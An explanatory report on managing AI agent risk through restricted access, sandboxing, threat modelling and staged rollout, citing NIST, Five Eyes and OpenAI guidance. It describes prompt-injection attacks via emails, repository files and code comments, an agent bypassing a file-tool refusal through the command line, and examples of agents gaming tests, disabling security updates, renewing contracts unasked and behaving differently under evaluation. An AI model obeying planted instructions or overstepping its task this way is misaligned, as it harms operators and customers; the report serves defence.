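# Standard risk management for AI agents: restricted access, sandboxing and staged rollout

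## What AI agents are and how organisations ordinarily manage risk

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only writes replies, an agent can edit files, send emails or place orders itself. Nearly all current agents run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce text in response to input. Businesses use agents to write software, deal with customers and process paperwork.

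A program that can take actions can also do damage, sometimes before anyone notices. Organisations have faced the same problem with new software and new employees, and have mostly handled it by granting them little access at first, keeping their work separate from anything vital, and expanding their role as evidence builds up that they are reliable. These practices are part of risk management, which has its own standards and sequence of steps. How they apply to an agent depends on the agent's components.

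### The parts of an agent

People who build agents divide them up in different ways. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counts three components: a model, tools and instructions. That is the scheme in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, uses only two. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. For managing risk it is worth separating five parts, because an organisation controls each of them by different means:

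- The **model** takes in text and puts out text.
- The **harness** is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. It corresponds to NIST's scaffolding. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, lists its duties as managing context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow.
- **Tools** are functions that the harness can run on the model's behalf, such as searching files, executing a command or calling another company's service.
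- **Memory** is the record of the session so far, plus any notes the harness stores for later sessions.
- **Credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens that get the agent's requests accepted by other systems.

A small programming job uses all five. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to create a like button. The harness first sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any stored notes about the project. The model can't open files itself, so it replies with a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the project for the code that displays a post. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the record back to the model. The model may then request an edit, followed by a run of the project's tests. If a test fails,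 the harness adds the error message to the record, and the model usually requests another edit. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the job into three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

An agent runs on a simple loop, which a University of Virginia course page shows in a few lines of code. The program runs any tools the model requests, adds the results to the history and calls the model again, until the model responds with plain text. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle for developers who build their own agents on the company's software. The model's outputs determine the order of actions and when the loop stops, with no sequence written beforehand, so the developer still has to check whether the button works.

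To finish the change, the harness has to send the edit to the repository, the shared store of the team's code, with an access token as its credential. The repository's server never interacts with the model. It grants whatever the token allows. If the token is the developer's own, the agent can do everything there that the developer can, including things unrelated to like buttons. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for online login, told NIST that this sharing of credentials between people and agents is the most pressing threat to agent systems today, ahead of any novel technical exploit.

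Everything the harness collects reaches the model as text, so an attacker can try to put an instruction in the data. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. Six government cyber security agencies give an example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. An agent monitors an inbox, and an attacker sends a phishing email containing text that tells the agent to download a file. The harness passes the email to the model, the model outputs a download request, and the harness carries it out, which puts malware on the machine without any employee clicking on anything. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls this type of attack "agent hijacking" and classes it as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the instruction in data the agent will later take in instead of addressing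 the agent directly. The terminology is still changing, and NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft taxonomy of attacks on agent systems released in November 2026, is open for comment until 18 December.

### The risk-management cycle

ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a general standard for managing risk of any kind, and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. NIST's frameworks are more specific to computing. Its Risk Management Framework covers a computer system from initial planning through approval and into use, and its Cybersecurity Framework groups an organisation's security work into six functions. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The frameworks use different terms for much the same sequence of steps, which correspond roughly as follows.

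| Step | ISO 31000 | NIST Risk Management Framework | NIST Cybersecurity Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the context | Scope, context and criteria | Prepare | Govern |
| Identify risks | Risk identification | Prepare | Identify |
| Analyse them | Risk analysis and evaluation | Categorize | Identify |
| Choose controls | Risk treatment | Select, Implement, Assess | Protect |
| Accept or reject the residual risk | Risk treatment | Authorize | Govern |
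| Monitor | Monitoring and review | Monitor | Detect, Respond, Recover |

Suppose a company wants the coding agent to work on its website. To set the context, the company decides what the agent is for, who answers for it and how much harm is tolerable. Adding a like button is the same programming job on a hobby site as on a bank's site, but the contexts are very different. NIST's *Topics for Community Discussion* (2026), a working paper on applying the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, includes several agent-specific decisions in this step: the permitted level of autonomy, acceptable tool use, and a risk class that reflects the use case, its potential impact and the agent's access.

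The organisation then lists what could go wrong. Some risks are common to all software, such as a flaw in the login system. In its request for information, NIST names three further classes of risk that come from the model. Hostile data can corrupt the model in training or mislead it in use, as in prompt injection. Someone may have planted a backdoor in the model. A model that nobody has tampered with may also do harm, for example through specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of a goal but defeating its purpose. A coding agent would be doing this if it deleted a failing test so that the remaining tests pass. The six agencies divide the risks differently, into five categories including excessive privileges and unclear accountability.

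The next step, analysis, is to rank the items on the list by importance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise rating an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For example, a change to the live customer database may be hard to undo, unlike an edit to a separate copy of the code.

Once the list is in order, the company chooses controls. It can also avoid a risk altogether by not using an agent. The six agencies suggest that organisations first consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process, and OpenAI advises builders to confirm that a job needs an agent, since a conventional deterministic program may be enough. If the company goes ahead, it can apply two of the practices this report covers, default restriction and sandboxing. Default restriction means that an agent may do only what it has been expressly permitted to do. It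 goes together with least privilege, the principle that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The coding agent, for example, might be allowed to propose changes to one repository but not to publish them. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. The coding agent's sandbox might hold a copy of the website's code and no customer data. Access rules determine which of the agent's requests other systems accept, while the sandbox limits what any command run on the agent's own machine can reach.

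Some risk always remains after controls are in place, and this is called residual risk. For example, a tightly confined coding agent can still write a subtle bug that gets past both the tests and the reviewer. Someone with the necessary authority must accept the remaining risk, require more controls or cancel the project. NIST's Risk Management Framework makes this decision a formal act, in which a named senior official authorises the system to operate and takes responsibility for the risk.

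Organisations use monitoring to check whether their earlier judgements were right. For agents, NIST suggests keeping logs of prompts, retrieved content, tool calls and approvals, preparing to disable an agent's identity quickly when something goes wrong, and testing the repair before switching the agent back on. Suppliers of agents have adopted the same sequence. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, a guide for corporate security teams, for example, covers assessing risk, limiting access and actions, and planning for monitoring and response.

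In a staged rollout, a company widens an agent's users, tasks, access or independence in steps, each conditional on evidence from the last. This repeats the cycle several times, so staged rollout doesn't belong to any single step of it. At each stage the company accepts a small residual risk, watches what happens, and uses the results to decide whether to accept a larger one.

### Where the practices come from

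Access control and isolation come from computer security. They began on shared mainframes, where the operating system had to keep each user's programs out of other users' files. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it, so that a forgotten rule leads to a refusal rather than a leak. They also wrote that every program and user should have the least privilege the job requires. Isolation adds a second barrier for code that nobody has vetted. In the 1990s, for example, web browsers ran small Java programs from strangers' websites inside a sandbox that kept the programs away from the user's files.

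Staged release comes from software operations, the work of keeping online services running. Engineers send a new version to a small share of servers or users, compare its error rate with the old version's, and then either release it more widely or withdraw it. They call this a canary release, after the birds that miners carried underground to warn of gas.

Employers manage the risk of new staff through probation and delegated authority. A new clerk may approve refunds up to a modest sum while a manager approves anything larger, and the limit rises as the clerk builds a track record. The limit is there because the employer is not yet ready to rely on the clerk's decisions about larger refunds, even though the clerk is capable of issuing them.

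Staged rollout for agents borrows from both canary releases, which limit how many people a fault can reach, and probation, which limits how much a newcomer may decide alone. Agents seem to need both limits. *Agent Security RFI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, submitted to NIST, argues that access control and monitoring are old concerns, but that traditional software executes predefined instructions while agents interpret their inputs and select their own actions. An organisation that deploys an agent therefore has to trust its judgement as well as its execution.

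The borrowed practices rest on assumptions. A canary release depends on the program behaving for a million users much as it did for the first thousand. Probation depends on conduct under observation being a fair guide to later conduct, but the six agencies already warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations.

### The official starting point

Governments have started from the view that an agent is a computer system and that the existing rules for computer systems apply. In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, all from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), say that AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT because they depend on the same kinds of computers, programs and network connections. The agencies conclude that organisations should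 handle agent security within established cyber security frameworks instead of building a separate discipline. They also caution that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always translate well to autonomous agents, and that both the security tools and the standards for agents are immature.

The agencies' practical advice is much more cautious than the general principle. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, and to assume for now that agents may behave unexpectedly. Nobody puts a blanket limit like that on ordinary business software, so the agencies evidently do not think the established frameworks are enough yet.

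The American consultation reached similar conclusions. NIST requested public comments in January 2026 and published a summary of them in May. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents present novel security threats, that worry about those threats is holding back adoption, and that fundamental cyber security principles remain relevant but will need adapting. According to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's independent digest of more than 80 substantive comments, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one, and the most frequently recommended set of controls was least privilege, isolation and supervision while the agent runs.

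There are reasons to discount this consensus somewhat. NIST had explicitly asked for threats "unique" to agents, which makes agreement on novelty less surprising. Many of the commenters, including Amazon and Microsoft, sell these systems, and the trade associations wanted guidance to stay voluntary. Firms that already follow the existing frameworks also have an obvious reason to prefer extending them. The comments show the field's working assumption, but judging whether the adapted controls work requires evidence from incidents and measurements.

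NIST also leans this way. It received more than 1,400 comments on its draft profile for AI and cyber security, some asking for a separate section on agents. Its staff preferred to add agent-specific advice only to the parts of the Cybersecurity Framework where agents make a real difference, because they thought organisations would find a standalone section harder to put into practice.

The definition of an incident is already being adapted to agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing federal definitions do not fit cases in which an authorised agent causes the harm. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a new category, the "control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. In a control incident, agents take significant uninstructed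 actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in a cyber security incident the computer system is the target. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment on its own initiative can therefore cause a control incident even though nobody has broken into anything. If a prompt injection leads it to make the same payment, the agencies do not class the case as a control incident, because they count an attacker's instruction as an instruction. The document uses the term "super intelligence" where NIST's January request used "AI", but its definition of an agent system is otherwise nearly word for word the same.

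## Estimating how much harm a deployment could do

Before a company can choose sensible limits for an agent, it needs to know what the agent could do wrong and roughly how much harm that could cause. Security engineers call this threat modelling. They list what a system can do, what could make it do harm and what would help prevent that, preferably before anyone turns the system on. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies behind the Five Eyes guidance, issued interim advice in August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the centre wants organisations to model the threats first and use the results to choose any additional controls.

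Suppose an online grocer wants an agent to help with customer complaints. The agent will read each case, summarise it and draft a reply, and an employee will check the reply and send it.

### What the agent can reach

The assessment starts by listing the agent's task, the inputs that can influence it, its access, and the effects it can complete by itself. The task of the grocer's agent is to summarise and draft. Its inputs are customers' emails and attachments, order records, notes from staff and web pages about deliveries. The emails and attachments are untrusted because anyone can email a grocer, and the web pages are untrusted too. The agent has access to the customer database, the case file and a tool for opening web pages. By itself, it can read a record, save a note or a draft, and request a page. An employee sends the replies, so sending isn't on the list of effects.

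OpenAI's enterprise guide, published in August 2026, offers three measures for comparing deployments based on such lists. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, change, call or send to. Its blast radius is the harm it could still do with the company's controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can cause before someone or something else must decide.

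A control can improve one of these measures and leave another almost unchanged. OpenAI gives the example of an agent, much like the grocer's, that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. If a person must approve each outgoing message, the agent can't send a harmful email on its own. But the agent has already read the customer's records by the time the approver sees the draft, and rejecting the draft doesn't undo that. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the harness may also have sent the contents of the records there. Requiring approval for emails also doesn't stop data from leaving by other routes. The grocer's agent could include a customer's home address in the URL of a web page it requests, which would reveal the address to the website's owner.

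OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit the data an agent can read and the effects it can have outside. The grocer's database, for example, might release only the record of the customer whose case is open. A mistake or an attack would then expose one customer's details instead of everybody's.

Companies can easily miss access they never meant to grant. The NCSC advises them to count access keys and logged-in sessions as part of the blast radius. If the grocer runs its agent on a computer where someone is logged in to the payroll system, the assessment should cover that system, even though the agent's task doesn't involve payroll.

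### Tracing each path to harm

Next, the company traces each untrusted input to the worst effect it could lead to, looking for a limit along the way that does not depend on the agent. The grocer's paths would include the following.

| Untrusted input | Harmful effect | Limit outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| An email asks for another customer's address | The reply discloses it to the sender | The employee who checks the reply |
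| An email tells the agent to open a web page whose address contains customer data | The site's owner receives the data | None, unless the browsing tool opens only approved sites |
| An email tells the agent to look up many customers | Their records reach the model's supplier and the logs | None, unless the database releases only the open case |
| An attachment tells the agent to note that the customer is owed $500 | A colleague later pays it | Whatever check the colleague makes before paying |

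A limit is independent if it would still hold when the model does exactly what the attacker wants. A standing instruction such as "never disclose customer data" is not independent, because the model that reads the attacker's text also has to apply the rule. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence, and the NCSC warns against relying solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

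OpenAI describes such a path for a coding agent. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in a private repository, where a file contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes. The agent's credentials let it propose a fix but not merge it into the main code, and egress controls, which limit where the agent can send data, help contain anything that goes wrong. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing harmful reaches the live product. OpenAI recommends testing this by hiding malicious instructions in otherwise useful material and checking at the affected system that the limit held.

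An agent can also cause harm through other systems. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a sandboxed agent that can start a company's automated release process, which runs outside the sandbox with production passwords and permission to change the live service. An attacker who plants instructions in a code comment could get the agent to trigger a release that nobody approved. The sandbox would not prevent this even if it worked perfectly, so anyone estimating the potential harm has to consider what the agent's actions can set off in other systems as well as the agent's own permissions.

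Goel, who works at Microsoft, also ran a small experiment to test where along a path to put the limit. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did four kinds of task, each ten times without protection and ten times with a simple defence.

| Unsafe behaviour | Defence | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a command line when reading and writing files would do | A list of permitted tools | 40% | 0% |
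| Following instructions planted in a repository | A filter on the text the agent reads | 90% | 50% |
| Reading passwords left in its environment | Removing the passwords | 100% | 0% |
| Running a script that leaks secrets | A policy check on scripts | 100% | 0% |

The three defences that worked in every run restricted what the agent could do or obtain. The weakest defence was meant to clean up what the agent read, and Goel attributes its weakness to the difficulty of telling planted instructions apart from legitimate material in the same file. The numbers deserve little weight because they come from one older model, four artificial scenarios and ten runs apiece. But the pattern supports OpenAI's advice to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

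### Five categories of risk

Tracing paths from untrusted inputs will miss some harms, because an agent can do damage without an attacker. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates so the system never has to restart. A company can use the agencies' five categories of risk to check for risks it has overlooked.

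The agencies illustrate the privilege category with a procurement scenario. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through it, gains all of the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, because a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The scenario also has elements of the other four categories.

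| Category | What it covers | In the procurement scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access, stolen or faked identities | The agent can reach finance, email and contracts |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, poor separation, outdated permission checks | The organisation reviews permissions only once |
| Behaviour | Misread intentions, specification gaming, deception, manipulation | The agent carries out crafted requests as if they were routine |
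| Structural | Failures that spread between connected agents and tools | Other agents trust the procurement agent, and a minor tool gives the attacker a way in |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions, logs that hide who caused what | The logs show a trusted agent doing normal work, which delays detection |

The compromised tool would have looked harmless if assessed on its own, so the agencies consider it insufficient to analyse a system one component at a time. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangerous interactions between the parts of a system, including parts that work as designed. OpenAI suggests starting with separate components, such as credentials and tools, because that is easier. It probably is, but a company that stopped there would miss the procurement attack. The scenario's maximum completed effect is an approved payment, and the obvious independent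 limit is a second decision in the payment system, made by someone who doesn't rely on what the agent says.

### From impact to expected loss

Suppose the grocer's agent does well and the company considers letting it pay refunds. The following figures are invented. The agent makes 1,000 refunds a day, most of them about $4 for a missing item, and gets 0.5% of them wrong. A wrong refund costs $40 on average, for example because the agent pays back a whole order that arrived intact. The expected loss, which is the average over many ordinary days, is then:

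1,000 × 0.005 × $40 = $200 a day

The loss on the worst day could be much larger. Suppose the payment system rejects any single refund above $100. If an attacker finds wording that gets the agent to approve every request at the maximum, 1,000 refunds cost $100,000. A daily cap of $5,000 on total refunds cuts that loss to one-twentieth. The expected loss stays at $200, because refunds on an ordinary day total about $4,200 and never reach the cap.

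The cap is this effective only because ordinary refunds are small. If correct refunds also averaged $40, refunds on an ordinary day would total $40,000, and a $5,000 cap would stop the agent after about 125 of them. The company would need a cap of more than $40,000, which would reduce the worst-day loss by little more than half. The limit on single refunds doesn't restrict how many the agent makes. An agent that somehow made 10,000 refunds in a day could lose $1 million under the $100 limit alone, but still only $5,000 under the daily cap.

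The $200 figure also leaves out the bad days. If a $100,000 day came once every 500 days, it would add another $200 a day to the long-run average, or $10 with the cap. The cap therefore reduces the true expected loss, but nobody at the grocer knows by how much, because that depends on how likely such days are.

An average is not always what a manager needs. A small grocer can absorb a loss of $200 a day, but losing $100,000 in one day might close it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which is about attackers' use of AI, notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain that an insurer must hold much more capital against the more variable of two risks with the same expected loss.

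### Why likelihood is harder to estimate than impact

The grocer can work out its worst case from its own settings, which someone can inspect and test. The result could still be wrong, because a limit may fail or, as OpenAI points out, an update may let a connection that only reads data change it too. The 0.5% error rate and the chance of a successful attack have to come from other sources.

Insurers usually estimate losses from past claims, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reports that systematic claim histories do not yet exist for agents. The paper uses records of cyber losses and software failures to judge how large a loss might be, but declines to use them to estimate how often losses will occur. Realistic testing could be another source of estimates, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes test environments close to the real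 world as intractable.

The limited record suggests that incidents have become rarer relative to use, while the largest cases have grown. Trout and colleagues report that an index of incidents involving leading AI systems roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They caution that the data is noisy and covers a short period. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over fabricated claims in AI search results, with tens of millions of dollars in contracts at stake. Both cases involve systems that only produced text, so they are an indirect guide to the harm from agents that can move money.

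A company's own records are a limited guide because they describe the agent as it used to be. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how far an organisation can use its logs to predict the effect of a change. They recorded 7,200 runs of an agent in a sandbox where every action went ahead, then considered two stricter rules that would each refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. The log was not enough to predict the effect of either rule, because it contained no example of what the agent does after a refusal. The researchers had to restart the affected runs from saved copies of the sandbox. This took half as many calls to the agent as a full live test and led to the same decisions.

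They also found that logs need to record when harm occurred during a run. If a new rule would have stopped a run at its third step, but the log shows only that the run ended in harm, nobody can tell whether the rule would have stopped the run before the harm occurred. For rules that simply stop the agent, missing this information raised the upper limit on harm that the researchers could certify by as much as 2.5 times.

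The agent may also change without the company doing anything. Zhao and colleagues warn that past logs stop being representative if a supplier changes the model but keeps its name. Even announced changes come quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and conclude that it will be hard to keep models based on past losses up to date. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes with refunds, but the company is also likely to give it more to do.

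Harm is harder to estimate because attackers adapt to defences. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most security tests use a fixed set of attacks, and that defences typically do worse when the attacker can query the protected system and refine the attack. Attackers are also getting faster. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) covers a 30 November alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about software that uses AI agents to carry out intrusions. The agency found that these tools leave the underlying techniques unchanged but let attackers target more organisations by more routes. A company therefore can't infer much about next year's risk from having escaped attack last year.

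An attack also makes the 0.5% error rate unreliable for estimating harm. Ordinary errors are scattered and average out over 1,000 refunds, but wording that works for an attacker may work repeatedly, and anyone can pass it on. Trout and colleagues note that employees fall for phishing too, but no single update changes how all of them think. Over 80% of deployments depend on three model suppliers, so the same flaw could appear at thousands of companies at once. For the grocer, it makes more sense to cap losses on the worst day than to argue over whether the error rate is 0.5% or 0.3%.

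### Which tasks are suitable

Given this uncertainty, the Five Eyes agencies put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Their rule limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and nobody needs to estimate a probability to follow it. But the rule is very restrictive if read strictly. It would exclude the grocer's agent even before the agent pays any refunds, because customer records are sensitive. It would also keep coding agents out of many private repositories, where companies most want to use them.

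OpenAI's guide assumes that companies will use agents for such work. It recommends starting with a clear purpose and narrow access. As a team gains evidence that the limits work, it can consider giving the agent more to do, provided that it understands and has approved the added authority, and can still monitor the agent and recover from mistakes. OpenAI also argues that controls that obstruct legitimate work push people towards tools with less oversight. OpenAI sells agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable, because none of a company's controls apply when an employee pastes customer records into a personal chatbot account.

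The disagreement is over how far to expand agents' access and autonomy at present, and what evidence should be enough to justify it. The agencies' guidance recommends expanding both in phases, which would make little sense if agents had to stay on trivial tasks forever. In separate advice published on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also tells organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". In its August advice, the NCSC asks whether an agent's autonomy is proportionate to the organisation's tolerance for risk. Many companies may not be ready to judge the evidence for expansion. In a Deloitte survey that Trout and colleagues cite, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

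OpenAI's condition is evidence that the limits work, which is easier to get than evidence that the agent will behave. An engineer can check in an afternoon that the payment system rejects a refund of $101, or any refund that would take the day's total past $5,000, whatever the agent requests. A year of correct refunds is much weaker evidence that the agent will withstand an attacker's attempts to manipulate it. By this reasoning, the grocer has a good case for letting the agent pay refunds under a tested cap, even though moving money sounds high-risk. It has a much weaker case for giving the agent access to the whole customer database, however well the agent has done so far, because no cap can undo a leak, so the agencies' restriction is the safer rule for that kind of access.

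## Restricting access by default

Restricting access by default follows a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call fail-safe defaults. One advantage is that people soon notice a missing permission. If the grocer forgets to permit something its agent needs, the work stops, an employee complains and the grocer adds the permission. If the grocer had instead listed only what is forbidden and left out something harmful, everything would seem normal until the harm occurred.

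Default refusal achieves little if the company then permits almost everything, so the company also needs least privilege. Besides limiting damage, least privilege shortens investigations. If only two programs can pay refunds, the grocer has only two to examine when money goes missing.

Agents often start with broad access. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), coding agents routinely inherit the user's files, credentials and network access once installed, and then read untrusted text as if it were harmless. No one has to grant this access explicitly, because the agent runs on the developer's account.

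### One request from start to finish

Suppose the grocer's agent can now pay refunds. A customer writes that an order was missing an item, and an employee asks the agent to settle the complaint. The grocer could follow OpenAI's enterprise guide, which describes how to limit an agent's access to a single task.

The agent has an identity separate from the employee's. If it used the employee's login, the payment records couldn't show which of the two had paid a refund, and the grocer couldn't lock the agent out without locking out the employee. The employee signs in as usual, so the system can also identify whom the agent is acting for.

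The system then creates a task token, a digital record that ties the agent and the employee to a purpose and a set of limits. Here the token covers one complaint, one order and a refund of no more than the order's price. To use the payment system, the harness must exchange the token for a credential that works only for that system and one kind of action, and expires after a few minutes. A separate service holds the grocer's long-lived passwords. They never enter the text the model reads, so a planted instruction can't get the model to reveal them.

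When the agent requests the refund, the payment system itself checks which agent is asking, on whose behalf and for what purpose, and refuses if the order or the amount doesn't match. After the refund goes through, the credential expires and the agent can't issue another without a new task.

The check belongs in the payment system because an agent can usually do the same thing in more than one way. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The agents' access checks were built into individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write to a file, the same change went through on the command line. A check on the file itself would have blocked both attempts.

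An agent with a valid credential can take an unauthorized action even when the amount is permitted. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the price may both be within the payment system's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A token that covers only approved invoices would block the renewal, which a spending cap would allow.

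Setting access to expire prevents an agent from keeping permissions it no longer needs. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that has to carry a change from one file into a second. The agent needs the second file for only one step, but an ordinary sandbox or fixed list of permissions may leave it open for the whole run. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access when the step begins and withdraws it when the step ends. In an emergency, a company has to stop the agent and cancel its credentials separately. OpenAI points out that stopping a task might not invalidate a token that another service already holds, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

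Least privilege covers more than which tools an agent can use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which it applies, shown here with examples for the grocer.

| Level | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Tools available | The agent has no payroll tool |
| Each call | The agent can't use the refund tool while it is only summarising a case |
| Details of the call | A refund can go only to the card that paid for the order |
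| Data returned | The database leaves out the customer's other orders |
| Delegation | A second agent that translates the complaint gets the complaint and nothing else |

Permissions passed on through delegation are easy to overlook. In the coding agents that *Ring-0 by Default* examined, any helper agent inherited the permissions of the agent that started it.

### Why access by role is too broad

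Employers usually give staff access by role. Everyone in a finance department might be able to open the invoices, bank records and supplier contracts, whether or not that day's work involves them. According to Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, employers make this compromise because changing a person's access for every task would take too much of other people's time.

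Companies often set up agents in the same way. A companion paper, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), gives the example of an engineering department's agent asked to summarise one page of the company's internal wiki. The task needs one permission, but the agent's role grants twelve others, and an attacker who hijacks the agent could use any of them.

Roles are also hard to define correctly. Noyan drew up each department's permissions from a written company policy, then compared them with 600 realistic requests. In 46 instances, a request needed a permission the department lacked. Engineers, for example, couldn't read email, although they routinely received it from outside. The original roles also allowed more than almost any single task needed. After revisions to the policy and the permissions, three conflicts remained.

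With an agent, the company can avoid this compromise. The task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out the permissions in well under a second, before the agent starts.

### Computing permissions for each task

Noyan tested this idea on the same 600 requests. A language model wrote them for a fictional software company with six departments and, in a separate pass, labelled each with the fewest permissions it needed from a list of 15. One reviewer relabelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. Agreement was 0.917 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.967 after the same reviewer revisited the disagreements. The evaluation reports only the higher figure and calls the check independent, but 0.917 is the fairer figure. The labels still look good enough for a first test.

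The main system tested was RoBERTa-large, a language model that is tiny by current standards. It was trained on 500 of the requests and then predicted permissions for the other 100. It gave each permission a confidence between 0 and 1 and granted the permission if the confidence met a threshold, which was higher for riskier permissions. In the standard setting, the threshold was 0.7 for reading a database and 0.3 for reading an uploaded file.

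Such a system can err by refusing access that a task needs, which stops the work, or by granting access that the task doesn't need, which gives an attacker more to use. The table shows the share of the 100 test tasks in which each kind of error occurred.

| System | Needed access refused | Needless access granted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word-frequency method | 43% | 33% |
| RoBERTa-large, standard setting | 21% | 23% |
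| RoBERTa-large, loosest setting | 16% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model | 11% | 42% |

Of the two language models, RoBERTa-large was safer and Claude Haiku 4.5 was less disruptive. Noyan had decided beforehand that a good enough model would refuse needed access in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted would be correct. No setting of either model met both conditions.

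Combining role limits with task-based predictions still reduced exposure much more than role limits alone. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions has an exposure of 31 points. Role limits alone cut this to about 22 points on average, a 27.9% reduction. Adding the task-based predictions cut it to about 5 points, an 84.4% reduction. This measure overstates the benefit of strict systems because it counts every permission removed, including those a task needed. A system that granted no permissions would score 100%. In the combined system, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

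The role limits added only 0.2 percentage points to what the predictions achieved alone, and they did so by blocking permissions that two tasks needed. The limits may be more useful than this result suggests, because all the test requests were honest. An attacker who can alter a task's description can make the system grant too much access, and the role would then limit how much.

A better model may not fix the remaining errors. Under the setting Noyan recommends, a quarter of needless grants were for one permission, reading the database. It covers both harmless and confidential tables, so no single prediction about it can be fully right. Noyan concludes that splitting up such permissions matters more than improving the predictions. The grocer, for example, would be much better served by a permission to read the order in the open case than by one to read the whole customer database.

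Other tests suggest that models in general are poor judges of how much access a task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced a benchmark of 120 command-line tasks in which a model has to decide which files an agent may read, change or run. According to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models left out permissions the task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making a model more cautious would therefore reduce unnecessary permissions but cause it to leave out more of the necessary ones.

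Agents don't reliably choose the less powerful tool themselves either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another test, in which ten leading models made more of these errors when requests were incomplete or emphasized convenience, which is common in real requests.

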